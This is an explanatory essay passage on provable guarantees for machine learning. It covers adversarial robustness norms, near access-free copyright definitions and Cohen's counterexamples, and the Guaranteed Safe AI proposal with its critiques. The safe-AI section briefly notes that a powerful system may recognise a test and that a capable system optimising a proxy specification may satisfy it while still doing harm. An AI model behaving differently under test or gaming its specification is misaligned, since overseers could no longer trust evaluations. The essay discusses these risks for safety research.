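Gilmer and colleagues doubt that many attackers would limit themselves to changes inside the ball. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the video or film a television screen to get past copyright filters, and their viewers don't mind. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system that an attacker could fool only with changes too small to notice, but found no compelling example.

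The norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole picture by one pixel hardly alters its appearance but is usually a large change by any of these norms. A larger L doesn't solve this, because the ball then includes pictures that look obviously different and still excludes the bag.

The proof is still correct, but it covers only attacks within the ball. A car has to handle inputs outside the ball anyway, such as signs blown over by the wind and pedestrians wearing shirts with road signs on them.

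### A model that never saw the work

Copyright allows a more natural comparison. To prove infringement in the United States, the owner of a work must show that the defendant had access to it and produced something substantially similar. Two poets who independently write the same poem have both done original work. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) turn this into a definition for models that produce text or pictures by comparing the model with a "safe" one trained without the work in question.

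Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model answers prompt x with output y, and let safe_C be a model trained without access to the copyrighted work C. The model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt, output and copyrighted work,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y | x).

The same limit applies to the chance of producing anything substantially similar to C. If the safe model would write a certain poem by coincidence once in 10³⁰ attempts, a model with k = 10 would write it at most about once in 10²⁷. The limit holds for any single prompt, but if the prompt contains the whole poem and asks the model to repeat it, the safe model would repeat it too, so the definition permits the copy. Vyas and colleagues think this is reasonable because people don't blame a word processor for text that its user pastes in.

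The formula looks like that of differential privacy, but it limits only what the model outputs. A model could store its entire training set in its parameters and still satisfy it, as long as it didn't output the works. Satisfying the formula also requires no added noise. The developer splits the data in two, so that each copyrighted work is in only one half, and trains a model on each. The final model gives every output the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scales these up so that they add to 1.

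Suppose that half the time, each model prints a poem memorised from its own half of the data, and otherwise the two models behave identically. Each poem has probability 0 under the other model, so the combined model never prints either. The remaining probabilities add up to 1/2, so they must be doubled to add up to 1, which gives k = 1.

Vyas and colleagues also tested a filter on the output of a model trained on all the data. They added many copies of two pictures to CIFAR-10, and the model often reproduced them. The filter rejected any picture that was more than 2⁵⁰⁰ times as likely under this model as under either half-data model. It removed 3.5% of the output, and none of 2,000 pictures that passed was a copy. They estimate that a model that had never seen a given picture would reproduce it exactly with a probability of around 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so the bound for exact copies is minute even after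 multiplying by 2⁵⁰⁰. It would be weaker for pictures that are merely similar.

### How a near access-free model can copy

Cohen (2025) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that a model can meet this kind of guarantee and still output its training data word for word. One of the proofs builds on an observation by Thomas Steinke, who also co-wrote the critique of average-case privacy.

Copyright protects the words of a book but not its ideas, so a user may ask for a rhyming book of advice about setting out in life. A training method could file each work under a description of its ideas and print the work when a prompt matches that description. The model trained on the half of the data with the book would then print it with probability 1, and the other model with probability, say, 10⁻³⁰. Taking the lower of the two probabilities for each output gives 10⁻³⁰ for the book and 0 for everything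 else. When these values are scaled up to add to 1, the book's probability becomes 1, so the combined model is certain to print it.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Vyas and colleagues, which lets k depend on the prompt. Here k is about 100, and 2¹⁰⁰ times 10⁻³⁰ is roughly 1, so the bound permits the copy. Fixing k in advance doesn't solve the problem either, because the definition has no composition rule. Each answer can leak up to k bits of the training data, and Cohen constructs a model from which a user can recover all of it with enough queries.

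Cohen built these training methods to break the definition, and accepts that the definition may still give useful protection in many ordinary settings. Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann also object on legal grounds, pointing out that someone who copied a work can't defend themselves by showing they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else.

### Protecting careful users

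Cohen's repair guarantees protection only for users who would be unlikely to copy in a "clean room", where the model's training data contained neither the work nor anything derived from it, because no model can stop someone who is determined to copy. Training is (κ, β)-clean if every user whose chance of copying in the clean room is at most β has a chance of at most κ with the real model. The user may send any number of prompts and may know the ideas of the work, or even the work itself.

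Differentially private training meets this definition if the dataset is "golden", meaning that no copyrighted work has more than one item in the data that copies it or derives from it. Removing that item gives a neighbouring dataset, so the usual inequality applies. If the data draw on N copyrighted works, Cohen proves that the guarantee holds with

κ = (e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ.

The factor N makes this demanding. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, e^ε · N is about 30 million. Someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk of copying would need a clean-room risk of about 3 in a billion, even if δ were zero. (Cohen gives one in a million for this example, which seems to leave out e^ε.) Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could reduce the risk to between one in a million and one in a billion, so the toast requires close to the lowest risk such a user could reach. With ε = 1 and 20,000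 works, a clean-room risk of about one in 540,000 would be enough.

Cohen calls a golden dataset big enough to pretrain a large model "hopeless", but thinks one with tens of thousands of items is feasible, which could be enough for fine-tuning. Checking that users are careful is harder, because even they can't measure their own β. Cohen admits to having no good argument that people can avoid copying works they know, except that they seem to do it every day.

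The definition does suggest a practical rule about who should pay for copying. Cohen proposes that the company behind a model compensate the copyright owner if the copied work appeared too often in the model's training data. Experts can determine this by searching the data, without judging how careful the user was.

### A proof about a model of the world

A much more ambitious proposal would extend guarantees to any harm an AI system might do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing can't give enough confidence in a powerful system, because people will try to defeat its safeguards and the system may recognise a test. The paper's alternative has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system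 meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

How hard this is depends on the task. One of their examples is an AI system that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to be free of certain kinds of security flaw. The world model needs to cover only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Another example is an AI system that diagnoses patients, for which the world model has to cover the human body and the causes of disease.

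Critics focus on cases like the second. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, and could rule out design errors for every permitted input. They had no such proof that the landing would succeed or that a transistor wouldn't fail. Biology is harder still. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says the proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

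Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate much of this and reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If its chance of being wrong at each step is at most q, a proof that covers n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − q)ⁿ. But the resulting guarantee may be weak. If q is one in a thousand, a proof that covers 1,000 steps is only guaranteed to hold with probability at least 37%. To raise that to 99.9%, q has to be one in a million, and someone has to justify that number with evidence about the world.

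Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. But a verifier needs a more complete model than an attacker does, because it has to cover every plan that might work instead of finding just one. The attacker's model could also be a neural network that nobody understands, while Dalrymple and colleagues want a model that people can inspect.

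One proposal is for the model of human behaviour to list a set of things that people might do, and for the verifier to check the system against all of them. This avoids having to predict what anyone will do, but it also forbids more. For example, if the model allows a reader to do anything at all with a chatbot's answer, hardly any useful answer can be proved harmless.

Proponents' best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least requires writing them down. The written assumptions may still be false, but critics can challenge them individually, as privacy researchers did when they found that programs shuffled their data, although the privacy proof required random sampling.

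Researchers are still looking for ways to build such models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an AI agent learn both a predictive model of its environment and a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. The proposal draws on earlier work in which researchers could measure the error from this simplification. It is still a research plan and doesn't yet offer a model of a hospital or a city.

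### Stating the right theorem

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proving strong guarantees took highly specialised labour, even for fairly simple properties of software. They hoped that AI systems would take over much of this work, and suggested training such a system only on mathematics and computer science so that it would know little about the outside world.

Readers could trust the proofs, however long, without reading them. They would need only to understand the theorem and trust the checking program, which Dalrymple and colleagues say can be a few hundred lines long. But the program can't verify that the theorem is the one readers need.

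AI safety researchers have not agreed on a statement to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A developer could use a simpler stand-in, such as a list of forbidden topics, but a capable system optimising for it may satisfy it and still do harm.

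A guarantee can also fail because it is stated too strictly. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and generally intelligent if it always matches or exceeds human ability. They prove that no system can be all three. The result depends on the words "never" and "always", so it doesn't rule out a safe system that does better than people at most tasks and declines the rest.

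Better provers also can't prove a false theorem. An ordinary image classifier isn't robust to small changes in its input, so Lecuyer and colleagues had to add noise to get a classifier they could certify. A trained language model may likewise lack the property its developer wants to prove. Even when the property holds, proofs are hard to find, as the Alignment Research Center's unfinished work on trained networks suggests.

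One way around this is to verify what an AI system produces instead of the system itself. A model nobody understands could write a Rust program along with a proof that the program behaves like the C program it replaces, and a checker could reject the program if the proof failed. Proofs are likely to be useful for software first, because programmers can often say precisely what a program should do. But a proof that a program does what its owner wants doesn't show that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's server. Proving that would also require a description of the other server.
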